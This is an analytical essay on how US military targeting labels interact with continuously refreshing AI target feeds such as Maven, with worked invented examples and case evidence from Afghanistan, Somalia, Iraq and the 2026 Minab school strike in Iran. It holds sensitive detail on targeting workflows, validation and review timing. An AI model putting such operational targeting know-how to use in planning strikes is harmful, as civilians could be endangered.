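In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The removals might make military lawyers less willing to object to a strike, though that is hard to establish from outside. They did not in themselves change the law of war or the point at which a lawyer reviews a target.

The following month the Pentagon moved to close offices it had set up to reduce civilian harm. Their work included helping commands learn from past strikes. Without that work, it would probably be harder to compare predicted and actual casualties, as Lewis calls for.

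Hudson argues that the Pentagon has expanded its use of the Maven Smart System without a rule requiring a pause after grave civilian harm. He wants credible evidence of such harm to trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role. He compares this to how software engineers stop new releases when a service fails too often. He also notes that the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability or legality.

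A pause could stop a faulty model from repeating the same misidentification across hundreds of detections. It could also take away a tool that helps staff find civilians near a target, leaving them with fewer feasible precautions. The case for a pause is therefore strongest when the software probably contributed to the error. Investigators may not know whether it did in the first few days, so a short suspension while they find out is easier to justify than a long one.

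According to Hudson, a broader measure in the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would apply the Pentagon's AI policy to software that plays a significant part in developing targets, matching weapons to them or recommending strikes. That would cover most machine nominations, whichever label the target later received. The bill would not require an automatic pause or guarantee a public account after a strike.

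## How continuous refreshing changes the label

The JFC approves the JIPTL for a set period, such as the day covered by one air tasking order. Software that searches for targets keeps revising its nominations during that period, and may add, drop, move or re-rank them whenever new images arrive. Within hours, the running list of machine nominations on the duty officer's screen (the feed) can differ from the approved list in dozens of entries.

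The work behind the approved list is often even older, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff illustrate air tasking with a 72-hour timeline. The joint targeting coordination board makes a final check that the next day's plan is still valid.

A target's label depends on the lists and the plan, so refreshing the feed does not change it directly. But a refresh can prompt staff to change the label, lead them to apply the wrong one, or leave a correct label on a target that no longer matches its folder.

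### Entries that appear or disappear after approval

An entry that first appears after the JFC has approved the list is unscheduled if it matches a validated target and unanticipated if it does not. It is not a planned target, however high the software ranks it.

The label can still change during the day. Suppose staff are considering a strike on a newly found radar at 01:00, and at 02:00 a board validates the radar and adds it to the JTL. The radar was unanticipated at 01:00 and is unscheduled at 03:00. The radar itself hasn't changed, but the new label is correct because people have since examined it.

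An approved target that disappears from the feed stays on the JIPTL, and keeps its mission, until someone with authority removes it or cancels the strike. It may have disappeared because forces destroyed it, but it may also have driven into a tunnel or be hidden by cloud. The drone may have flown elsewhere, or an engineer may have raised the confidence score an object needs before the program displays it.

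Even after a strike, an entry's disappearance is weak evidence that the target is gone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect a first damage report one to two hours after information arrives, and a fuller one based on several sources after four to six hours. They warn that the enemy may use camouflage or deception to hide or exaggerate damage. The enemy may also repair a target within hours, so an entry could disappear and return the same day.

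The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one seemingly isolated target from a list may make the whole list ineffective. Suppose planners have chosen three bridges to stop an enemy force from crossing a river. If cloud hides one bridge and staff drop it from the list, destroying the other two may achieve little. Those two strikes would then offer less military advantage, while the risk to civilians near the bridges would be the same.

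### The same identifier on a changed object

An entity keeps its identifier wherever it goes and however the enemy uses it. If the listed launcher moves 14 kilometres overnight, it keeps its identifier, its place on the JTL and its mission, so it is still a planned target. But the planned aim point may now be an empty field. For a precision weapon, a certified analyst has to measure a new aim point in three dimensions.

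Estimates also go out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe all estimates from capabilities analysis as specific to one situation and warn that relatively minor variations can affect them. In the earlier example, an occupied house was 150 metres from the launcher, and the invented hazard radius for a small guided bomb was 120 metres. If the launcher moves 40 metres towards the house, the house is 110 metres away and inside the hazard area, so the low estimate no longer holds. A move that small might not be visible on a map of the whole district.

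A change in how a target is used can undermine its validation. A school occupied by enemy troops can become a military objective if attacking it would offer a definite military advantage. If the troops leave, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write, forces may no longer be able to treat it as one. The school's identifier and coordinates stay the same throughout, so a program that compares only those would not detect the change.

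Validation can also become out of date when the object hasn't changed. It tests a target against the commander's guidance, which the JFC may revise as the operation moves between phases. Suppose the JFC decides to spare fuel sites because friendly forces will need them later. A depot that passed validation last week no longer meets the guidance, but its entry on the feed looks the same.

The electronic target folder can make such changes hard to trace. A web service compiles the folder from databases and image stores each time someone requests it, so the duty officer may see newer material than the validation board saw. This helps with the decision to strike, but unless staff saved a copy, it may be hard to establish later what the board approved.

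### Merged and split records

Tracking software links separate sightings into a history for each object, and some links will be wrong. Suppose the listed launcher and an unlisted fuel truck drive under the same bridge, and only the truck comes out. If the software attaches the truck to the launcher's record, the truck appears on the screen with the launcher's validation, mission and label. This mistake is especially dangerous because the officer sees a complete history of approvals that were given for a different vehicle.

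A program can also count one object as two. When a launcher moves, its record may stay at the old location while a new entry with no record appears at the current one. Staff may treat the new entry as unanticipated and repeat work that a board has already done. They may also miss a restriction in the launcher's folder, send two missions against one vehicle, or report two launchers destroyed.

Some mergers are correct, such as when analysts establish that an apparently unknown vehicle is the listed launcher. Its label should then change from unanticipated to planned or unscheduled. The new label corrects a mistake about the vehicle's status, whereas the radar's status actually changed when the board validated it.

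The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) limits who can alter records in the Modernized Integrated Database. Organisations with the right permissions can create their own records in some parts of the database. In the controlled part, only accounts belonging to the responsible producer, an organisation assigned to that subject, can create, update or delete records. Others can nominate a new record or request a change, which the responsible producer reviews.

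Under these rules, a merger or split should not reach the controlled records without review. But the duty officer may be looking at a different system, which can combine two entries on its own map before anyone requests a change to the database. If the producer approves a mistaken merger, the error could spread to hundreds of nodes, because the database continuously copies its contents between them.

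The database is also incomplete. In 2016 a centre within the Defense Intelligence Agency assigned identification numbers to terrorist-related targets but did not enter the numbers or associated information in the database. A program that searched only the database could therefore find no match for a target the centre had already numbered.

### An invented example: 200 approved targets and 260 entries

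In this invented example, the JFC approves a JIPTL of 200 targets at 18:00 for the day starting at 06:00. Planners assign a mission to each target overnight, so all 200 are planned targets.

At 06:00 the feed has 260 entries. Of these, 150 are from the approved list, 40 match validated targets that staff did not select for the day, and 70 match no record. Thirty of the 150 approved targets have changed so much that the target folder and CDE no longer describe them. The other 50 approved targets are not on the feed.

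The size of the feed is plausible. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that the system found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day in 2022. That is a daily total, though, not the number of entries on a screen at one time.

| Group | Number | Label at 06:00 | What staff still need to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, unchanged | 120 | Planned | Make the usual checks before the strike |
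| Approved, changed | 30 | Planned | Confirm the match, validate again, redo the estimate, then confirm, change or cancel the mission |
| Listed but not selected | 40 | Unscheduled | Confirm the match and validation, prepare an estimate, obtain an engagement decision |
| No matching record | 70 | Unanticipated, if staff consider them for action | Identify, search the records, validate, estimate, obtain an engagement decision |
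| Approved, missing from the feed | 50 | Planned | Find out why they are missing, then keep or cancel the mission |

One of the 120 unchanged targets is a fuel depot with a strike set for 09:00, so it is a scheduled target. Staff check that destroying it still serves the objectives and that nothing around it has changed. The crew or the controlling agency keeps watching for changes until the strike.

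The launcher is among the 30 that have changed. At 18:00 it was in a wood, and aircraft had orders to strike it when it came out. It is now beside a village 14 kilometres away. It remains on-call because staff selected it and nobody has cancelled the action, but the old estimate assumed there were no houses nearby. Staff need a new aim point and a new estimate, and they need to review the restrictions around the village. If they cancel the mission but keep the launcher on the JTL, "unscheduled" becomes the best label.

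A radar on the JTL is one of the 40 targets that staff did not select. Analysts expected it to be under repair for another week, so nobody nominated it, but it starts transmitting at 05:10. It is now available but still unscheduled. Staff may have no detailed estimate for it, and striking it might mean diverting aircraft from the depot.

One of the 70 unmatched entries is a vehicle under netting at a farm. If an analyst sees that it is a tractor, it never becomes a target and needs no label. If it looks like a rocket launcher and staff consider striking it, they should treat it as unanticipated and search the records while they evaluate it. If it can wait, they can pass it to deliberate targeting.

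One of the 50 missing targets is a command vehicle that disappeared from the feed at 02:00, when cloud covered the valley. Two aircraft are still due to strike it at 07:30, so staff have to find out whether it has left or is only hidden, and decide how long to hold the aircraft for it.

The missing targets and the unmatched entries probably overlap. If an approved target moves and the program fails to recognise it, the target is recorded as missing from its old location and as an unknown object at its new one. Suppose 20 of the 70 unmatched entries are approved targets that moved. Then at most 50 entries are unanticipated targets, and only 30 of the 50 missing targets are really missing. Checking every missing target against every unmatched entry would take 3,500 comparisons, but a program could quickly rule out most of them by object type or distance travelled, leaving a short list for analysts.

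### How long the review takes

Staff have 140 new or changed entries to review: the 30 that have changed, the 40 listed but not selected, and the 70 with no record.

| | 30 an hour | 80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | 2 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Time for 140 entries | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Finish, if one reviewer starts at 06:00 | 10:40 | 07:45 |

Manson reported the two rates for Bloomberg from one targeting officer's account of how many targets he could sign off in an hour without Maven and with it. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had given her an unclassified demonstration of the Maven Smart System in about 2023, before her magazine article appeared.

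The rates are one officer's account of his own output and do not come from a controlled trial. They measure his speed but not how many of his decisions were right, and they do not show that he could revise a folder or prepare a CDE in the same time. Some of the gain may come from less searching and typing, which would leave as much time as before for judgment, and some may come from less scrutiny of each target. The two figures alone cannot separate these explanations.

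If a proper check takes ten minutes per entry, as in an earlier example, one reviewer needs 23 hours and 20 minutes to check all 140 entries. That is almost the whole day for which the JFC approved the list.

The feed keeps changing during review. The 140 entries built up over 12 hours, or about 12 an hour. If new entries keep arriving at that rate, a reviewer who handles 30 an hour needs about 7 hours and 38 minutes to clear the queue, and one who handles 80 an hour needs about 2 hours and 3 minutes. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each entry handles six an hour, so the queue keeps growing.

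The Army's stated ambitions imply similar speeds. According to Defense News' *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets per hour* (2024), one goal was for a team of 20 or fewer to identify and strike 1,000 targets an hour with Maven. A team of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each target, including the work of organising the strike. The goal is not evidence that a team has achieved this rate.

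More recent figures are higher but harder to interpret. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, says that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 a day, or about 208 an hour, reviewing every target would take about seven people working at any one time if each reviewed 30 an hour, or three if each reviewed 80. But "process" could mean much less than preparing a target for a strike, so some targets might not need a full review.

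Manson told Hendrix that US Central Command says AI has cut some work from hours or days to as little as seconds. She also argues, according to GZERO Media, that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. Her concern is reasonable given those time savings, but establishing how many errors get through would require comparing decisions with what the objects turned out to be.

Staff can reduce the load by reviewing only the entries that somebody may want to strike that day. Suppose 35 of the 140 entries fit the commander's current priorities. At ten minutes each, those 35 take 5 hours and 50 minutes, so two reviewers could finish in about three hours. The other entries can wait, as long as nobody strikes them before they are reviewed.

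### Rules for fixing the label

The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not specify when a label becomes final, but several rules are possible.

**Fixing the label when the JFC approves the list** takes almost no time and gives every group in the invented example the right label. It also prevents anyone from relabelling a target after a strike goes wrong. But it ignores decisions people make later. A radar that a board validates at 02:00 would still be unanticipated at noon, and a target whose mission the commander cancelled at 04:00 would still be planned. The launcher beside the village would have the same label as the unchanged depot, so an officer who took "planned" to mean "fully reviewed" might rely on the old estimate.

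If the label were fixed at engagement, someone would have to check the lists and the plan just before each strike. At 15 seconds a check, 100 strikes would take 25 minutes of staff time over the day. The label would reflect later decisions, but it would come too late for the review, when staff need it to work out which approvals are missing.

This rule is also open to manipulation. Staff could find a vehicle at 06:20, validate it at 06:40, add a mission to an amended order at 06:45, strike at 07:00 and report it as a planned target because they had selected it during the current cycle. But forces select every target before they strike it, so on that reading no target they struck would be a target of opportunity. A better reading is that the selection has to come from deliberate targeting.

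Validation could expire after a fixed time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set no such limit in their account of the targeting cycle, and come closest when they write that intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns if "considerable time has passed". Under a 12-hour limit, validation would have expired for all 200 approved targets by 06:00. Reviewing the 120 unchanged targets would add four hours at 30 an hour, or an hour and a half at 80. Most of that time would be spent on objects like the depot, and reviewers who approve hundreds of unchanged entries may stop looking closely.

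A fixed limit can also be too long, since a launcher may move a minute after validation. Varying the limit with a target's mobility would make more sense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff link mobility to how quickly information about a target's location goes out of date. Expiry is still useful because it can catch changes nobody has noticed, such as troops leaving a school that no sensor has observed for two weeks.

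**Requiring fresh validation after a material change** is closest to existing doctrine, because staff already revalidate planned targets during execution and may change or cancel the action. Revalidating the 30 changed targets would take an hour at the slower rate and about 23 minutes at the faster one. The other 110 entries need review under any rule before forces can strike them.

The rule depends on someone noticing the change and recognising that it matters. If staff counted only moves of 100 metres or more, they would miss the 40-metre move that brought the house into the hazard area. A better test is whether the change could alter a conclusion behind the approval, such as what the object is, whether it is a lawful target or whether the estimate is low. Software could flag the launcher's move by comparing its new position with those of nearby houses, but it might not detect that troops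 had left a school. People should decide which changes are material, especially because the Joint Chiefs of Staff consider work with rapidly changing or perishable data poorly suited to automation.

A log should record every change of label. Software could enter the time and the old and new labels, and a person could add the reason. Adding reasons for 140 entries would take 35 minutes at 15 seconds each. The log should contain only changes, because saving the status of all 260 entries every ten minutes would produce 18,720 rows in 12 hours. It should also distinguish a new decision about a target from the correction of a mistaken match.

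A log could help a supervisor notice that a vehicle went from unanticipated to planned in 25 minutes. It would also help investigators after a strike if staff also saved the folder that the approver saw. It does not prevent a bad strike, because if the program confuses the fuel truck with the launcher, the log will simply record the wrong vehicle.

The best combination seems to be to validate a target again after a material change, log every change of label, and set a short expiry for mobile targets that sensors have lost. The log might record that the launcher was on-call at 18:00, that it moved to the village overnight, and that operations staff validated it again at 06:50 with a new estimate. Its label would be the same at both times, but an officer could see that the approval no longer relied on its position in the wood.

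## Whether the label has made a difference in real strikes

Records of real strikes offer some evidence on whether a target's label affects how soon forces strike it and how many civilians die. There is a reasonable argument that the label hardly matters:

1. The same standards apply to planned targets and targets of opportunity.
2. Staff meet those standards about equally well in both categories.
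3. The speed and safety of a strike depend on how staff meet the standards, whatever they call the target.

The first premise is broadly right about the written rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence in deliberate and dynamic targeting, and both are subject to the law of war and collateral damage estimation. The third premise is also plausible, since a database label cannot by itself cause someone to misidentify a vehicle. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which is about practice and cannot be verified from doctrine.

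### Speed: "Planned Dynamic" in Iraq and Syria

The clearest evidence on speed comes from the campaign against the Islamic State. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting* (Beckett, 2020) draws on interviews with five Army and Air Force officers, from lieutenant colonel to major general, who had worked with the deliberate targeting cycle there. Beckett was an Air Force reservist studying at the Air War College, and the paper does not represent official policy.

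Four of the five thought the deliberate cycle was too slow. One said staff could not get Central Command to approve the choice of weapon "for weeks". Another said targets passed through at least seven organisations during vetting. A third described separate organisations repeating the same intelligence review, weapon selection and collateral damage estimate. Beckett attributes the delay to this duplication and to shortages of intelligence staff and surveillance aircraft.

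One strike cell responded with a process called "Planned Dynamic", which bypassed joint doctrine and produced strikes in as little as three hours. Beckett wants the Air Force to adopt it as a third type of targeting, and wants the joint publication to describe it once it has proved viable.

The name does not show which label these targets had. A target was probably on-call if staff had already prepared an action against it, unscheduled if they had only listed it, and unanticipated if they first developed it during those three hours, however much they planned in that time. Beckett does not describe the steps in enough detail to tell which label applied.

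Officers would have had little reason to invent a new process if the existing ones had been as fast. But the evidence is thin. The three-hour figure comes from one interview, with Major General Andrew Croft, and is the fastest time, not the average. The paper gives no casualty figures, so it is unclear whether the new process removed only duplicated work or also removed checks that protected civilians.

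Resources also explain part of the delay. The one officer who did not name intelligence as a bottleneck had supported the battle for Mosul, the coalition's main effort at the time. Officers who worked on Syria complained of having too few surveillance aircraft, while those who worked on Iraq did not. A planned target in Mosul may therefore have moved through the process faster than one in Syria.

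### Civilian harm by category: Afghanistan, 2006 to 2008

The best evidence on civilian harm by category is older. Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008), which investigated US and NATO air strikes in Afghanistan, found civilian casualties in one planned strike in 2006 and one in 2007. Almost all strikes with high civilian losses were quick responses to events on the ground, often in support of troops under attack. The report's chapter on how forces used air power, *Airstrikes*, found no civilian casualties from planned strikes in 2008.

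Even the two planned cases are uncertain. In June 2007 a strike on a religious school in Paktika province killed seven civilians, but some military sources suggested that rockets fired from the ground had hit the school. In December 2006 a strike on a house killed four, but that strike may not have been planned.

According to the aviation publication AIN (2008), Human Rights Watch counted 556 civilians killed in 47 air strikes between January 2006 and July 2008, figures that NATO and US Central Command disputed. By that count, the two strikes that may have been planned make up about 4 per cent of the strikes, and their 11 deaths make up 2 per cent of the total. AIN also writes that there were no casualties in pre-planned missions, which overstates Human Rights Watch's finding.

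The risk per strike cannot be calculated from these percentages alone, because it also depends on what share of all air strikes were planned. If that share was only 4 per cent, planned and unplanned strikes were about equally likely to kill civilians. If it was a quarter, an unplanned strike was about 7.5 times as likely to kill civilians as a planned one. The second premise is therefore doubtful unless planned strikes were very rare.

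The difference in checks is more direct evidence against it. Before a planned strike, US and NATO forces formally estimated the risk to civilians and watched the area for hours or days. They also required positive identification of the target, and a pilot who saw civilians could call off the attack. When troops unexpectedly met the enemy, one of the few checks was a quick damage assessment by the controller on the ground, often under fire. Human Rights Watch quotes a senior US military lawyer who said that forces never struck a compound when they knew civilians were inside, and that "Problems happen when we don't know."

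Human Rights Watch did not conclude that every such strike was unlawful. The law requires only feasible precautions, and soldiers in an ambush may not have time to watch a house for six hours. But some battles that began as surprise encounters lasted for hours or days, with air strikes throughout. More precautions should have become feasible as time passed, and Human Rights Watch doubted that US forces took all of them.

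The harm came largely from the fighting rather than from the label. Troops in an ambush would have been in the same danger if someone had listed the attackers' compound the day before. The "unplanned" group in Afghanistan also included strikes in self-defence, which do not go through the targeting cycle. The US rules allowed force against a threat of imminent force, a lower threshold than NATO's, so two allied units in the same position could have had different authority to call in aircraft.

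The Afghan record suggests that "unplanned" was a useful warning that staff had probably done fewer checks, but it does not show that relabelling a target would have saved anyone. Changes in practice could also reduce harm among strikes with the same label. In July 2007 NATO said it would use smaller munitions and suspend attacks that might harm civilians. Human Rights Watch (2008) credits operational changes with lowering the rate of civilian casualties after a peak that month, but also points to later disasters, including a strike on a wedding party in July 2008.

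### Software: the Somalia figures

Shabibi's investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after the Pentagon introduced Project Maven's computer vision there. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, relies on Katrina Manson's reporting that this happened in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were based. The strike and casualty figures below come from a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

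| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that Airwars attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in the number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The increase in strikes could mean that software found more targets, or that the government had decided to strike more.

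The Trump administration had loosened the rules in 2017 by designating parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Before then, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, a target also had to pose a threat to the United States before the change, but afterwards membership of the militant group Al Shabaab was enough, and fewer agencies had to vet an attack. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, officers lower in the chain of command could also now approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

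The timing makes these effects hard to separate. Press reports of the new designation appeared about three months into Trump's term, roughly eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules and the "after" period came entirely after the change. A better comparison would be between strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Bot Mutiny reports Shabibi's own view that large-scale conclusions about AI's role are close to impossible.

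The counts also have weaknesses. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars had recorded 204 attacks since 2007 that the United States acknowledged, or 280 including unconfirmed ones. A broad count can catch covert American strikes that an official list omits, but according to a commentary on the Somali news site Hiiraan Online, it can also attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. If misattribution was more common in one period than in the other, the comparison would be biased.

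Official counts of civilian casualties are unreliable. US Africa Command repeatedly said in statements on individual strikes that it had assessed that no civilians were killed or injured, but Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, according to The Nation. Asked about the new investigation, a Palantir spokesperson said Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that introducing the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures and the policy changes do not contradict that finding, but they do not establish that the software caused the increase in civilian deaths.

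The totals also cannot show whether the label made a difference, because they do not separate planned targets from targets of opportunity. A strike on a militant whom staff had followed for weeks and a strike on a vehicle that a drone crew had just noticed count the same. The delegation of approvals could have affected both kinds of strike.

Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those figures don't apply directly to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country.

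### Software: Barisha and western Iraq

The software's role is clearer in a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was on it. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

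A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated but never released the results.

The vehicle was almost certainly not a planned target, although the raid itself was planned. The published account gives no sign that anyone had a record of the vehicle, so "unanticipated" is the most likely label if staff treated it as a target of opportunity. If the commander thought that its occupants were about to attack the raiding force, the strike may instead have been self-defence, which would carry no targeting label. The available record does not show which authority the commander used.

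On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is also right, the mistake came afterwards, when someone judged that the people in it were a threat. Better detection can increase harm in such cases, because a vehicle nobody notices is unlikely to be struck.

Another known death followed US strikes in Iraq in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine learning had helped identify the targets. Airwars describes this as the first time the US military had publicly said so about individual strikes. Airwars identified one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

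The military first judged it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, and later confirmed one death. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of The Independent's reporting, quotes a condolence letter to the student's family, signed by an Air Force general. The military was less definite about the software. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) contrasts Moore's statement with Central Command's later statement that it "did not know".

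Moore's statement links Maven to the targets in general, but not to the decision that led to al-Rawi's death. Computer vision might have found the site, confirmed what analysts already knew, or contributed nothing to that strike. The public statements also give no label for the strike. A series of strikes on chosen sites sounds like deliberate targeting, but that is not enough to classify the one that killed him.

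### The 2026 Iran campaign and the school in Minab

Hudson, citing Reuters, writes that by 2026 Maven had supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software found a target, or only that staff used it to compare aircraft or follow the mission. The total also doesn't separate deliberate strikes from dynamic ones. Because so few strikes were made without Maven, there is little to compare the rest with, and even a complete casualty count for the campaign would be poor evidence about what the software changed.

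The campaign's best-documented failure was a strike on a target that was almost certainly planned. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) gives an estimated toll of 120 children and nearly 200 people in all. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

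US records still described the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the neighbouring base as one compound, but by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the record.

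No published account explicitly gives the strike's doctrinal label, but it is fairly easy to infer. The site was fixed, it had an existing target record, and commanders approved it while building lists for the start of the war. That makes it a planned target, probably a scheduled one. The building's use had changed, but its coordinates were correct and its identifier was the same, so a check of those two things would have found no problem.

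The commanders may also have been warned. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites a CNN report that the targeting system flagged some Iranian records as outdated, and that senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency". Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026) adds, from the same report, that analysts updated mobile and more threatening sites first, which left fixed sites largely unverified.

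That order of work is understandable, but a rule that made validation expire quickly only for mobile targets would not have covered the school. Validations of fixed sites need to expire too, though after a longer period.

Vetting, though optional, is the check most likely to catch such an error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but that does not show that anyone vetted this one properly or looked at recent imagery. Duplicate reviews can waste days, but the case counts against Beckett's suggestion that target recognition software might let the force abolish vetting, since one review with current evidence might have saved the school.

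The Minab strike gives some support to the argument that the label hardly matters, because "planned" did not guarantee a sound check, but this further undermines the second premise. In Afghanistan, staff often did less checking of unplanned strikes because they had no time, whereas in Iran they had years to correct the record and did not. The planned label could have made that record look more reliable than it was.

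The case does not overturn the Afghan pattern, because one strike is little evidence of how often planned strikes fail. It does show how severe a failure can be. With 150 to 200 deaths, it killed about a quarter to a third as many civilians as Human Rights Watch counted in 47 strikes over two and a half years. Errors in a target database can also recur, unlike a mistake in an ambush, because every strike that relies on old records has the same weakness.

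How much AI contributed is less clear. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. The old record, the unconnected tool and the reported decision to set warnings aside could have led to the strike without any AI. The investigators' report might show whether software gave the record more credibility or led staff to skip a check, but the Pentagon has not released it.

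Officials have said little. President Trump said it might never be possible to determine fault and that he did not think the United States was to blame. A White House official told CNN that the country "does not target civilians", and Defense Secretary Hegseth promised a thorough review. In October 2026 a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing, although other officials told The Straits Times that it had been nearly complete for months. The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it.

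The Los Angeles Times describes a non-public joint targeting doctrine document that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, so the 2018 edition is probably no longer the latest. Whether the new text changes the four labels is not publicly known. The revised document keeps vetting optional and still treats the Modernized Integrated Database, a 1980s system that often depends on manual entry, as the authoritative source for targets. An updated section covers guidance on reducing civilian injuries and criteria for positive identification.

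Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compared target records with public maps might well have flagged the school. But if CNN's sources are right, the system had already flagged records as outdated and commanders went ahead anyway. Another alert would help only if it blocked the target until someone had looked at new imagery and resolved the alert.
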